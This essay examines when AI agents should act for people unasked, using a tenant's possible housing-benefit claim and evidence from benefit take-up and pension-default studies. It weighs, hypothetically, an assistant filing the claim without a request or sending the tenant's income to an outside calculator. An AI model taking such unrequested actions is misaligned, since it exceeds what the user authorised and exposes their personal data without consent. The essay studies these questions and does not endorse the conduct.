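# When AI agents should act for people without being asked

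## What it means for an AI agent to act unasked

An AI agent acts unasked when it does something for a person without a request or standing instruction from that person to do it. Suppose an assistant has access to a tenant's email, calendar and bank account, and the landlord emails to raise the rent. The assistant checks the new rent and the tenant's wages against the published rules for a housing benefit, and finds that the tenant probably qualifies and probably did before the increase. The bank account shows no past payments of the benefit, and the tenant has never mentioned it. The assistant could say nothing, ask the tenant about it, offer a draft claim, or file the claim.

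Institutions have faced versions of this choice for decades. Governments pay some benefits to people who never applied, and employers enrol new staff in pension schemes automatically. Software designers have faced it on a smaller scale. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published principles for deciding when a program should step in by itself and when the disruption would outweigh the benefit. In 2025 and 2026 companies began selling assistants that read a person's mail and calendar, look for useful tasks, and in some cases carry them out.

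### Where the line runs

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey from September, give a definition precise enough to sort cases with. They measure every step an agent takes against the current instruction, meaning whatever the user has explicitly requested or set up as a rule. That instruction may be complete, vague or empty. A step is a proactive intervention if four conditions hold together:

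1. The system itself introduces something the instruction does not entail, such as an opportunity to help, a moment to start, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to an outside action.
2. It had a real alternative, which could be silence or simply finishing the task as given.
3. It chose on the basis of its beliefs about the user's aims, the surroundings and the likely consequences.
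4. Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a task the two share.

An agent is not acting unasked when it fills in the details of a request. If the tenant writes "find out whether I can get help with the rent", then checking the housing benefit is the job, and the order in which the assistant reads the government's web pages is a detail of it. If the assistant also filed the claim, it would be acting unasked in the middle of a task the tenant had set, because the tenant only asked it to find out. Much unasked action is probably like this, where the request covers only part of what the agent does.

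A timer doesn't count as acting unasked either, even though its message starts the exchange. If the tenant sets a reminder for 1 April to look into benefits, the tenant has chosen both the message and the time, so the software has nothing left to decide. Steps that a protocol forces on the agent are also excluded, because Tang and colleagues see no proactive decision when the agent cannot stay silent.

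Broad standing goals are harder to classify. Suppose the tenant once typed "help me save money". Under the survey's definition, an agent that then chooses when and how to do so is still being proactive, because the goal entails neither choice. That seems right, since if a broad goal counted as a request for everything that might serve it, "unasked" would describe almost nothing the agent did afterward. The test has to be whether the instruction calls for the particular act, and "help me save money" does not call for a filing with a government office in the tenant's name.

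Acting unasked is different from having autonomy or permission, though people often confuse them. An agent can complete an explicit request without checking back, and an agent with no power to act can still volunteer advice. Tang and colleagues also separate the user's instruction from a "permission ledger", a verifiable record of which objects, purposes and actions the user has authorised and until when. If the tenant let the assistant send email months ago to arrange a house move, the assistant might now be technically able to email a benefit claim. The claim would still be unasked, and whether the old permission covers it is a question about consent.

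### Silent, ask, assist, act

At any moment, in the survey's scheme, a proactive agent is in one of four modes.

- Silent: nothing visible happens for now. The assistant goes on observing, and may bring up the benefit next month when the tenant sits down to do a budget.
- Ask: the assistant puts a question, to get a fact, a preference or a permission. Does the tenant have savings above the limit? Should the assistant look into a claim?
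- Assist: the assistant offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the tenant can reject, perhaps a note of the likely monthly amount with a completed but unsent form.
- Act: the assistant uses tools, commits resources or changes something in the outside world. Here, it files the claim.

In this scheme, staying silent is a choice with its own value, because the agent can still help later. Besides the mode, the agent also decides the content (which question to ask or which draft to offer) and the delivery (a phone alert at work or a line in the morning's summary). A person might welcome a draft claim delivered one way and find the same draft a nuisance delivered the other way.

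Tang and colleagues warn against ranking the four modes from timid to bold. A question reduces the agent's uncertainty but takes the user's attention. A draft leaves the user formally in control, but it steers the choice and encourages the user to rely too much on the agent. Acting saves the most effort, but it raises problems of permission, how to undo mistakes, and who is responsible for them. For a tenant overwhelmed by paperwork, three careful questions might be more of an imposition than one finished form.

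Preparatory work that the user does not see is hard to place in the four-mode scheme. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity more loosely, as anticipatory behaviour meant to meet a user's needs "without an explicit request", and distinguishes three depths of intervention: prepare, suggest and execute. Suggesting corresponds roughly to assisting, and executing to acting. Preparing means gathering or organising material without showing it to the user or applying any change. The tenant cannot tell an assistant that worked out the claim overnight from one that did nothing. In the four-mode scheme, the classification depends on how the assistant did the work. If it only kept reading records it could already see, it stayed silent. If it typed the tenant's income into a government eligibility calculator, it acted, because it used an outside tool, and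 it sent out personal details before the tenant knew there was anything to discuss.

### What is on sale

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in 2025, first for Pro subscribers. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that Pulse drew on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, to deliver a set of updates once a day. These could follow up on a project, suggest resources for a long-term goal or remind the user of a commitment. At launch, Pulse therefore started research on its own and then assisted the user.

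Simo argued for it partly on grounds of fairness, since wealthy people have always had human assistants who anticipate what they need, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. Simo also argued that such a system can help people who do not think to ask or do not know how. This applies more directly to the tenant, because people cannot request a benefit they have never heard of. It is also the strongest argument for unasked action in general, and it does not depend on the merits of any one product.

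Meta followed in September 2026 with Muse, a personal agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it proactively helps people with their goals and suggests ideas. Much of what Muse does alone begins with a goal the user has shared. It works toward that goal by opening a browser, filling out forms or negotiating, and continues after the user closes the app. It also makes suggestions unprompted. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Muse checks with the user before what Meta calls sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users decide separately whether it may read their email and whether it may send any.

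OpenAI's Dots arrived three weeks after Muse, on 29 September. A dot works in a browser on a dedicated cloud machine, and plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that it can monitor ongoing work and either suggest or complete the next step, asking for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". One of its examples closely resembles the tenant's case, where the agent also finds money the user could claim and reads the rules unasked. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the store's price-match policy, but starts a refund request only after the user approves.

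An agent can start acting unasked after the user has done very little. Ortiz (2026), a technology reporter and self-described sceptic about agents, describes in *Dots opens up* how she set up a dot and gave it no further input. It began sending her notifications about things it had observed, and they amazed her. This is one reporter's experience, but it is unasked action in the full sense, because she had not given the agent even a vague goal.

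Muse's audience is better documented than that of Dots. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said about 25% of the people who had created a Muse used it daily, according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, which would be roughly two and a half million people. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* disclosed an earlier count from internal data, some weeks after the launch, in which more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and more than 3 million gave it at least one prompt. Around a million people therefore used the agent in a given week without telling it to do anything. Some of them may have been reading what it had sent them unasked, though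 the figures don't show whether they were. For Dots, the guide to scale is who has access. Since 2 December, it has been available worldwide to subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, Pro and the two Business plans, with Enterprise workplaces included by default.

According to the companies, a Muse or a dot could complete the tenant's claim overnight and wait for approval in the morning. Neither company lists benefit claims among the actions that need approval, but a claim would presumably count as sensitive. These are sellers' descriptions of how their products should behave. The discussion of limits covers how well the approval checks have worked in use.

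### Whose agent it is

So far the assistant has belonged to the tenant, who installed it, connected the bank account and can disconnect it. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what a dot does on its own and can pause it at any time. If the agent gets something wrong, the person it works for is well placed to notice.

Now suppose the housing agency runs the AI system. The system searches tax and tenancy records for people who qualify but have not claimed, and it finds the same tenant. The tenant never chose this system, may not know it exists and cannot pause it. If the system misread the rules, the mistake would affect every household in the same position at once. But the agency knows things the tenant's assistant has to guess, because it holds official records and applies the rules itself. It can also start paying, while the assistant can only apply and wait.

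The two settings call for different safeguards, and evidence from one does not necessarily apply to the other. Most of the good evidence on acting for people unasked comes from governments and employers, usually with no AI involved, so it is more relevant to the agency than to the assistant. An institution's system must also be acting *for* the person to count here. If the agency ran the same search to find tenants it had overpaid, that would be enforcement, even though the tenants hadn't asked for it either.

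Even an agent on the user's own phone does not always work for the user alone. According to Сизов, Meta intends to keep Muse free for most people and to take a share of the commerce that passes through it. An unprompted suggestion to buy something can then benefit the company as well as the user. The tenant's benefit claim is simpler than many cases that will arise, because nobody earns a commission on it.

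### Burden, take-up and defaults

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term administrative burden for what people go through in dealing with the state, and divide it into three costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews, fees and waiting. Psychological costs include the stigma of claiming, the stress of the process and the sense of being at an official's mercy.

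An agent affects the three costs unequally. A single message could remove most of the tenant's learning costs, and a completed form could remove most of the compliance costs. Stigma might not change at all, and a tenant who dislikes having officials look into their finances may also dislike learning that an assistant has done so. Agents also add a burden, as Oh and colleagues point out, because people have to review and correct work they never asked for, which can take more effort than the work is worth.

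Take-up is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit or join a scheme. If 100 households in a town qualify for housing benefit and 60 receive it, take-up is 60%. That figure doesn't show why the other 40 didn't receive it. Some will never have heard of it, some will have given up halfway through applying, and perhaps a few knew all about it and decided against it.

A default is what happens to a person who makes no choice. The tenant receives nothing by default, because the benefit goes only to those who apply. Under automatic enrolment, the agency would pay every eligible household that didn't object, so the tenant would receive the money by default.

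To opt out is to leave an arrangement that applies by default. An opt-out protects people only if they know about it and can use it without much trouble, and it also matters who gets to make the choice. Since 18 November 2026, Dots have been available in eligible Enterprise workplaces unless an administrator opts out. The administrator decides this for the staff, although each employee still decides whether to create a dot. Meta lets Muse's users opt out of having their conversations train its models, but if a user never finds the setting, their conversations can still be used.

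### The order of the questions

Whether the assistant should file the tenant's claim depends on several questions, and the answers to the early ones affect the later ones. The first is why the tenant has not claimed, since a bank statement looks the same whether the tenant doesn't know about the benefit or has decided against it. The next questions are whether the tenant would want the claim made, how an agent could estimate that without asking, and whether filing it for the tenant's good would be help or paternalism. Two more are about permission: what counts as consent when a person has said neither yes nor no, and what limits the user, the developer or the law should set in advance. Until these are answered, there is little point in comparing the harm of an unwanted claim with the harm of a missed benefit, or in choosing between telling the tenant about the benefit, offering to claim it,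 preparing the claim and filing it. The last question before deciding is how acting would affect trust, because a tenant who feels spied on may disconnect the assistant and lose its future help.

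## Finding out why the person has not asked

At least five quite different histories could explain why the tenant's bank statements show no housing benefit:

- Ignorance: the tenant has never heard of the benefit, or wrongly assumes that people with jobs can't get it.
- Hassle: the tenant wants it, but gave up when the form asked for a year of payslips and a letter from the landlord.
- Inattention: the tenant meant to apply in March, and it is now June.
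- Stigma: the tenant is ashamed to claim, or dreads having an official go through the account.
- A considered no: the tenant knows roughly what the benefit is worth and doesn't want it, perhaps because a better-paid job starts next month.

A message mainly helps if the tenant doesn't know they can claim, and a completed form mainly helps if the hassle puts them off. An inattentive tenant needs a reminder when they can act on it, or a default that doesn't depend on anyone remembering. If the tenant is worried about stigma, a more private way of claiming might help, but an alert on a phone lying on an office desk might make things worse. If the tenant has considered claiming and decided against it, the assistant should not bring it up again.

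A person can also have several reasons for not asking. A tenant might half believe the claim would fail, find the form long and expect to be embarrassed by a rejection, and may not be able to say which of these is the obstacle.

### Removing one obstacle at a time

Researchers can't see people's reasons either, but they can remove one obstacle for a randomly chosen group and count how many more people come forward than in a group left alone. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, did this with SNAP, the US food assistance programme once known as food stamps. In 2016 they studied about 32,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, but not on SNAP. The two programmes have similar income limits, so most of these people probably qualified for SNAP too.

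A control group received nothing. A letter-only group got a letter from the head of the state's human services department, with the typical monthly benefit and the department's phone number. Most people in this group also got a reminder postcard if they had not called after eight weeks. A third group got almost the same letter and postcard, but with the phone number of Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit whose staff interviewed callers, filled in and submitted their applications, and helped with the documents. Within nine months, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of the letter-only group and 18% of the group offered help.

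Because the two letters were so alike, the trial separates the effect of ignorance from the effect of hassle fairly well. About 30% of people called in each group. Of those who called the department, 23% ended up on SNAP, compared with 45% of those who called Benefits Data Trust. So roughly one caller in five knew about SNAP and wanted it enough to call, but would claim it successfully only if somebody else did the form.

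Inattention probably kept some people from enrolling. In the letter-only group, 11% of people enrolled when they were also sent the postcard, compared with 9% when they weren't. The postcard mostly repeated the letter, so the extra people who enrolled had probably overlooked or forgotten the letter. Reminders also raised enrolment in California's health insurance marketplace. *The Role of Behavioral Frictions in Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment and Risk*, by Domurat, Menashe and Yin, reports an experiment that varied the information 87,000 households received by post. Reminders of the enrolment deadline raised enrolment by 1.3 percentage points, or 16%.

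Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used some arithmetic to test whether the people who did nothing in Pennsylvania could have been making a considered choice. Applying takes about five hours, which they valued at $75. An older person entitled to more than the minimum got $178 a month on average. Over three years, after allowing for a one in four chance of rejection, such a person could expect about $4,800 from applying. If people like this were turning SNAP down with full knowledge, something other than time, such as shame, would have to cost them about $4,700, some 60 times the cost of the time. It seems much likelier that they did not know what they could get.

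By the same arithmetic, though, a dislike of applying worth about $350 would explain why people entitled only to the minimum of $16 a month stay away. Plenty of people might feel that much reluctance about an interview and a pile of documents. Of the people whom the letters and the help brought in, 44% got only the minimum. When the state rejected applications from the group with help, it was also more often because the applicant had withdrawn or missed an appointment, which suggests that some were half-hearted about applying.

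An AI agent could first compare the money available with the effort of getting it. The more money there is relative to the effort, the less likely it is that an informed person has turned it down. If the tenant is missing $300 a month, the assistant should suspect ignorance, hassle or inattention, though it can't rule out strong feelings about claiming. If the amount is $16, the tenant may not think it's worth the trouble.

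### How much a short form matters

Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, studied people who had not claimed a benefit that was easy to claim. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a US government payment, made through the tax system, to people in low-paid work. The two economists worked with the tax authority, the IRS, to write to 35,050 people in California who had filed a tax return for 2009 and appeared to qualify for the credit but had not claimed it. All of them had already ignored one notice about it. Together they had left $26 million unclaimed. To get their money, they had to complete and sign a short worksheet and post it back in a stamped envelope.

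The researchers varied the letter. A dense version close to the notice that people had already ignored drew claims from 14% of recipients. A simpler notice and worksheet raised that to 23%. The longer worksheet had included unnecessary questions about conditions that, according to the tax records, every recipient already met. Putting the maximum possible credit in the headline raised the figure to 31%. Across all versions, 22% of recipients responded, and they claimed about $4 million.

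Other changes made no difference to the number of claims. Some notices gave the time the worksheet would take, and some worksheets promised that nobody would face a penalty for an honest mistake. Two headlines were meant to reduce stigma. One presented the credit as something earned: "You may have earned a refund due to your many hours of employment." The other said that four out of five people claim it.

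Bhargava and Manoli concluded that stigma plays little part in unclaimed EITC, and in their surveys low-income respondents did not see the credit as especially shameful. But that conclusion doesn't transfer easily to other benefits. People claim the EITC by post from the tax office, with no caseworker and no card to show at a supermarket till, so a headline meant to reduce stigma had little to remove. For SNAP, by contrast, a survey cited by Jo, Zhang and colleagues in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) found that 27% of likely eligible people who were not on the programme gave stigma as a barrier. About half of eligible people wrongly believed that they did not qualify, and said they would apply if they were sure they did.

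The people in the trial had already missed two chances to claim the credit, once when they filed and again when the first notice came. An agent that took their silence as a refusal would have been wrong about at least one in five of them.

### When messages did almost nothing

Well-designed messages do not work everywhere, however. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six trials in California in 2018 and 2019 in which they did not increase take-up. These trials were far larger than the earlier ones, with more than a million households in the biggest. People who might be missing both the federal credit and a newer state one got a letter or a text message from the state tax agency, a county welfare office or a non-profit, depending on the trial. Some messages gave the average credit and some a personal estimate. Others offered a hotline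 or the address of the nearest free tax preparation site.

None of the messages had a meaningful effect on how many households filed a tax return or claimed the credit. In three of the trials, the researchers ruled out an effect as large as half a percentage point, and in the smaller ones an effect above 1 or 1.5 points. People did read the messages. In one trial, about 10% of those who got a text clicked on the link, and the rate was highest, at 11.6%, when the text gave a personal estimate. But they claimed the credit no more often than people who had received no message.

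Linos and colleagues think the main reason is the size of the task. The people in the earlier EITC trial had already filed a return and only had to complete a short worksheet. Many of those in California had to file a return, some for the first time, before they could claim anything. Several messages mentioned free help, but getting it meant finding the office, coming at the right hours, gathering documents and perhaps booking an appointment. In Pennsylvania, people who called were already talking to the person who would fill in the form.

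This is convincing, but it doesn't explain the letter-only group in Pennsylvania. Those people also had to fill in a long application themselves, yet their enrolment nearly doubled. Perhaps it mattered that they were already on Medicaid and that the letter came from the department that ran both programmes. Four of the California trials took names from a marketing company's database, and some people may have thought the offer of free money was a scam. But in the other two, county welfare offices texted people who were already receiving food assistance from them, and those trials failed too. In one of these, 43% of households had filed before the texts went out, which left fewer people to persuade. Linos and colleagues also suggest that some families feared the immigration authorities would use their tax returns, and better information about the credit wouldn't remove that fear.

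Messages to people who don't file taxes can have some effect. The American Bar Foundation (2022) summarises a large field experiment in which IRS letters about free tax preparation modestly raised filing, and many of the new filers claimed the EITC. Linos and colleagues cite an earlier outreach trial that raised filing by about half a percentage point. The trials therefore found either no effect or a small one. For people who still had a whole tax return to do, no letter or text in these trials had nearly as large an effect as having someone fill in the form with them by phone did in Pennsylvania.

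An assistant that sends the tenant a note about housing benefit, with a link, has done roughly what the Californian text messages did. If its designers count clicks on the link as success, they will think the notes are working even when nobody is getting any money. Clicks are still useful evidence about why a tenant hasn't applied. A tenant who reads about the benefit, checks the amount and then stops has shown some interest, so ignorance of the scheme was not the only obstacle. The hassle of applying becomes a more likely explanation, and offering to fill in the form becomes a better next step than sending a second note.

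### The case for leaving the hassle in place

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that hassle can be useful because it keeps out people who need the help less. Suppose a benefit is worth $100 to everybody and claiming it takes five hours in a queue. Someone who could earn $30 an hour would give up $150 by queueing, so they stay away, while someone who could earn $8 an hour would give up only $40, so they join the queue. The government can't observe how much each person is able to earn, but the queue sorts them anyway. It wastes the poorer person's five hours, but Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that the better sorting can be worth more than the waste.

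If this is right, it matters to an agent in two ways. First, a tenant who won't spend an afternoon on a form perhaps doesn't want the money very much, so silence would be some evidence that the tenant has thought about claiming and decided against it. Second, if every household had an assistant that could claim without effort, paperwork would no longer screen anyone out, and the government would have to pay more people or find another way to choose among them.

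The argument depends on the kind of burden. An hour in a queue costs a well-paid person more, but twenty pages of official prose may well be harder for someone who left school early. An appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019), a study of disability benefits, shows that the same model gives the opposite result when the burden of applying is mental effort and falls more heavily on less able people. The hassle then drives away the people the benefit is for. AI agents mostly take over reading and form-filling, so they mostly remove the kind of burden that is hardest to defend with the 1982 argument.

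There is evidence for screening. Deshpande and Li describe a field experiment in Indonesia in which Alatas and co-authors compared automatic enrolment in a welfare programme with requiring households to apply in person. The requirement discouraged richer households more than poorer ones, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would have predicted.

Deshpande and Li's own results point the other way. They studied what happened after the US Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices. Staff there help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who is disabled, so a closure makes applying harder without changing the medical standard. The researchers compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs some years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%.

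The gap between those two numbers shows whether hassle mainly deters people who wouldn't qualify. Suppose an area had 100 applicants before the closure, of whom 50 got benefits, and 90 applicants afterwards, of whom 42 did. The success rate has fallen from 50% to about 47%, so the people who stayed away were more likely to qualify than those who still applied. If hassle had been screening well, the rate would have risen. The actual losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

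The added burden was fairly small. Waiting times at neighbouring offices rose by about five minutes, and the drive to the nearest open office by about ten. Deshpande and Li calculate that people at the margin behaved as though their time were worth $100 an hour, which is hard to believe of people with low earnings. More likely, small obstacles put them off for reasons that have little to do with the value of their time.

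How much harm the closures did depends on who is meant to receive the benefit. Deshpande and Li put the social cost of the closures at 5.4 times their social benefit under the government's standard. The harm is smaller under a stricter standard, and the closures did more good than harm if only people with the most severe conditions count as deserving.

### Who came forward in Pennsylvania

The Pennsylvania trial gives some support to each side. The people who enrolled because of the letters and help were better off than those who enrolled by themselves. SNAP pays less to people with higher net incomes, and the average monthly benefit was $146 in the control group, $115 in the letter-only group and $101 in the group that also got help. Enrollees in the two groups that got letters also had fewer chronic illnesses than those in the control group. These results fit the screening argument that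 lowering the barrier to enrollment brings in less needy people.

It also affects what the public gets for its money. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo estimate that each public dollar spent enrolling people through the letter was worth 93 cents to someone entitled to a large benefit but only 52 cents to someone entitled to the minimum, mainly because processing a claim costs a lot compared with a small benefit.

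But the 70% who never called were in worse shape than the callers. Their medical spending the year before had averaged $13,656, against $7,316 for callers, and they would have been entitled to somewhat larger benefits. Hardly any of the letters came back undelivered. These people also don't seem to have correctly predicted that they would fail, because judging by their records they were as likely as the callers to enrol. Some of the people who didn't respond to the letter or the promise of help seem to have been in real need.

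So the trial shows who responds to a letter, but not that the hassle was keeping out the right people. An AI agent will have a similar problem, because an assistant like Muse or a dot can only help someone who has set one up. The sick 75-year-old who doesn't open the post probably hasn't, although a relative might have. An agency's system could find that person in its records, but if it only sends another letter, it will miss the same people again.

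### One unanswered question about health insurance

The clearest evidence on inattention comes from *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Shepard and Wagner, 2022), a study of a Massachusetts public health insurance programme that was free for its poorest members. People first had to apply and prove that they qualified. The state then asked them to choose one of several plans, all free. Until 2010, if someone didn't answer, the programme enrolled them in a plan it picked. After it stopped doing this in 2010, people who didn't choose a plan got no insurance.

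New enrolment among this group immediately fell by 33%, with no similar fall in a slightly richer group that had never had automatic enrolment. The fall almost exactly matched the share of new members who had been enrolled by default, which was about a third. New enrolment jumped when the state briefly restored automatic enrolment in late 2010, and dropped when it ended. For comparison, the paper puts the effect of outreach and other light-touch measures in recent health insurance studies at 1 to 4 percentage points.

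The study rules out many other explanations. These people had applied to the programme, so they knew about it, and neither the long form nor shame had stopped them. Fewer than 4% had other insurance. If they had kept quiet because they knew the state would choose for them, more of them should have started choosing once the default changed, but Shepard and Wagner found no sign of that. The remaining explanations are mostly forgetting, not noticing, or going along with whatever happens. Failure to answer was more common among immigrants, people with unstable addresses and people moving over from Medicaid, which had a different process.

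The extra step kept out people who were younger and healthier than those who chose a plan, and the insurance was worth an estimated 28% less to them. That result fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument. But the people kept out also had 44% lower medical spending, so leaving them out saved less than it might seem to. In the paper's main estimate, a dollar spent on covering them did more good than a dollar spent on the people who chose. They were also poorer. If society gives even moderately more weight to a dollar's worth of benefit for people on low incomes, the best policy in the paper's model is to enrol everyone.

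This last calculation applies to insurance, where the people who value a scheme least also tend to cost least, but not to a fixed payment such as a flat $50 a month. The finding that a third of new members went from insured to uninsured because of one unanswered question does seem to apply more widely. But these people had all applied. In the terms used for AI agents, enrolling them was only partly unasked, because they had requested insurance and left a detail open. Silence from someone who, like the tenant, has requested nothing could still mean any of the five things.

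### What an agent can see

The evidence is about groups, but an agent has to guess about one person. An agency's system that finds an approved application with one box left blank, as in the Massachusetts case, can be fairly confident that the person wants the benefit. The tenant's own assistant can look for a half-finished form, a search for "housing benefit income limit", or an email from a friend who recommended applying. An unopened letter from the council suggests inattention. A rejection from three years ago might explain why the tenant hasn't tried again, but it may be out of date if the tenant's wages have fallen since.

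Each sign has more than one possible explanation. The tenant might have left the form half-finished because they ran out of patience, or because the question about savings made them conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the claim would fail. The point where they stopped helps a little. If they stopped at a request for documents, hassle is a reasonable guess.

Silence after a message is weaker evidence than it seems that a person doesn't want help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 eligible people who haven't claimed a benefit, 10 have decided against it and 90 would be glad of the money. The agency sends a letter, and 30% of the 90 reply, which is about the share who called in Pennsylvania. That leaves 73 silent people, so the chance that a silent person has decided against claiming rises only from 10% to about 14%. If the message were harder to miss and easier to answer, and 90%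 of the willing replied, only 19 people would be silent and the chance would be 53%. A clear question from an assistant, in a conversation the tenant is already having, is closer to the second case, while an alert among forty others is closer to the first.

An agent can learn more by asking the tenant two short questions than one, first whether they knew about the benefit and then whether they would want it. A bare "no thanks" could be a refusal or just a bad moment. People might also tell software things that they wouldn't tell an official. Jo and colleagues interviewed 10 people who had dealt with SNAP and been rejected at least once, and had them try an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and a state's SNAP policy manual. Some had felt that caseworkers treated them like criminals, and some felt guilty even after a neutral conversation. They expected to be less self-conscious with an AI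 system and to share more.

That is encouraging about stigma, but all ten participants had already applied. They were recruited from a Reddit forum about food stamps, and nine had a university or professional degree. They described what they expected from such a tool, and the study did not measure whether it led anyone to claim. The study also can't show how someone who has avoided the subject would react when an assistant raises it first.

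Some reasons for not asking leave no trace in the assistant's records. A tenant may have grown up hearing that benefits are for scroungers, a family may be afraid of the immigration authorities, or a couple may have decided over dinner to manage without the benefit. If they never wrote about it to the assistant, its records can't distinguish them from people who have never heard of the benefit.

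## Estimating whether the person would want it

An assistant that can't tell why one tenant is silent may still be able to estimate how many tenants in that position would want the claim filed. Here, "want" means what they would choose if they knew the main facts and had thought about it. If 95 in 100 would want it filed, it's a fair guess that any one tenant would. If only 55 would, that guess is close to a coin toss. Because these tenants have said nothing, the estimate has to come from indirect evidence.

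Economists have been collecting evidence of this kind for about 25 years by studying automatic enrolment in workplace pensions, which new employees pay into from their wages unless they object. This is the best-studied case of acting for people who said nothing, and it is a harder test than the tenant's benefit because enrolment reduces an employee's monthly take-home pay.

### One company, two defaults

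Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default for its 401(k), a tax-advantaged pension account that employees pay into from their wages. Before 1 April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone the plan's record keeper, choose to contribute between 1% and 15% of their pay, and divide the money among nine funds. From that date, the company enrolled all new employees at 3% of pay, in a cautious money market fund, unless they declined. In both periods, it added 50 cents to each dollar that employees with a year's service contributed, up to 6% of their pay.

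Among people who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, 37% were in the plan under the old rule and 86% under the new one. The company had also begun to let people join sooner after being hired, but Madrian and Shea found that this alone made almost no difference. Participation rose most in the groups that had been least likely to join, from 13% to 80% among the lowest paid and from 22% to 81% among black employees.

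Most people also kept the contribution rate and fund the company had chosen for them. Of the participants hired under the new rule, 76% were contributing exactly 3%, a rate only about one in ten earlier participants had chosen. Of all the new employees, 61% kept every default, staying in the plan at 3% with everything in the money market fund. Only 1% of earlier employees had chosen that combination.

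So the company may have guessed correctly that most people wanted a pension, but it almost certainly guessed wrong about which pension they wanted. Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12% of the new employees were saving at 3% but would have joined anyway at a different rate. Most people who chose their own rate chose 6% or more. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. If non-participants count as zero, the average across all new employees rose only from about 2.7% to 3.8%.

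Some employees seem to have taken the default, a money market fund, as a sign that the company thought it was a good choice. Madrian and Shea looked at longer-serving employees whom the company had never enrolled automatically and who had to choose their own funds. Those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to put all their money in the money market fund than those who had joined earlier.

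An agent that acts unasked has to guess both whether the person wants the action and how they would want it done. Filing the tenant's claim means choosing a start date, a bank account for the payments, and perhaps whether to ask for earlier months as well. A tenant who is happy about the claim may still dislike some of these details, but may leave them unchanged because the agent seemed to know best.

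### Smaller gains over a working life

Early studies mostly measured the effect of automatic enrolment on people who were still at the same company. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) also counted the people who left. It compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after nine American companies introduced an automatic policy with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Four of the companies introduced automatic enrolment, two that already had it added automatic increases, and three introduced both. Automatic increases raise the contribution by 1% of pay each year unless the employee stops them.

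When the researchers projected forward from the first year, as readers of the early findings might have done, they estimated that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. Their fullest estimate is 0.6%. For someone earning $40,000, the two estimates come to $1,040 and $240 a year.

Part of the gap closed because people hired under the old rules joined or raised their contributions on their own over the following years. Many people also left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. Departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash instead of keeping it for retirement. Fewer people than expected also accepted the automatic increases. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%, but in a sample of 21 companies, Choi and colleagues found that 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and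 29% the third.

Nine companies is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who leave a job join an employer with the same kind of plan and behave there as they did before. But Choi and colleagues cite much larger datasets that show similar losses. In one, covering more than 2 million people, 40% of those leaving a job cashed out everything.

The catching up in these results suggests that many of the people who had said nothing were just slow to join. Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick (2005), in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, describe the same pattern at three companies, where 26% to 43% of employees had joined on their own after six months and 57% to 69% after three years. Some of that rise may come from less committed employees leaving the companies, but the rise is hard to explain if most of the people who said nothing had decided against the pension.

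The cash withdrawals are only weak evidence that automatic enrolment had enrolled people who didn't want to save. At the time, an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 without the former employee's consent and post a cheque, and nearly all the money in accounts that small went out as cash. People withdrew a smaller share of the money in larger accounts, though they still took about 35% from those holding between $10,000 and $20,000. When Choi and colleagues compared accounts of the same size, people hired under the automatic policies cashed out at about the same rate as people hired before those policies began, or a slightly higher one.

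### Borrowing to replace the money

An employee who puts 3% of their pay into a pension and then runs up an overdraft to cover the rent has probably gained little, and might well have preferred not to be enrolled. Participation figures can't show this because they don't include employees' borrowing.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Borrowing to Save?*, looked for such borrowing after the US Army began enrolling its new civilian employees automatically. After four years, automatic enrolment had raised people's total contributions by 4.1% of one year's salary. The researchers found no significant change in credit scores, or in debts other than car loans and first mortgages, and little sign of financial distress except possibly more mortgage debt in foreclosure.

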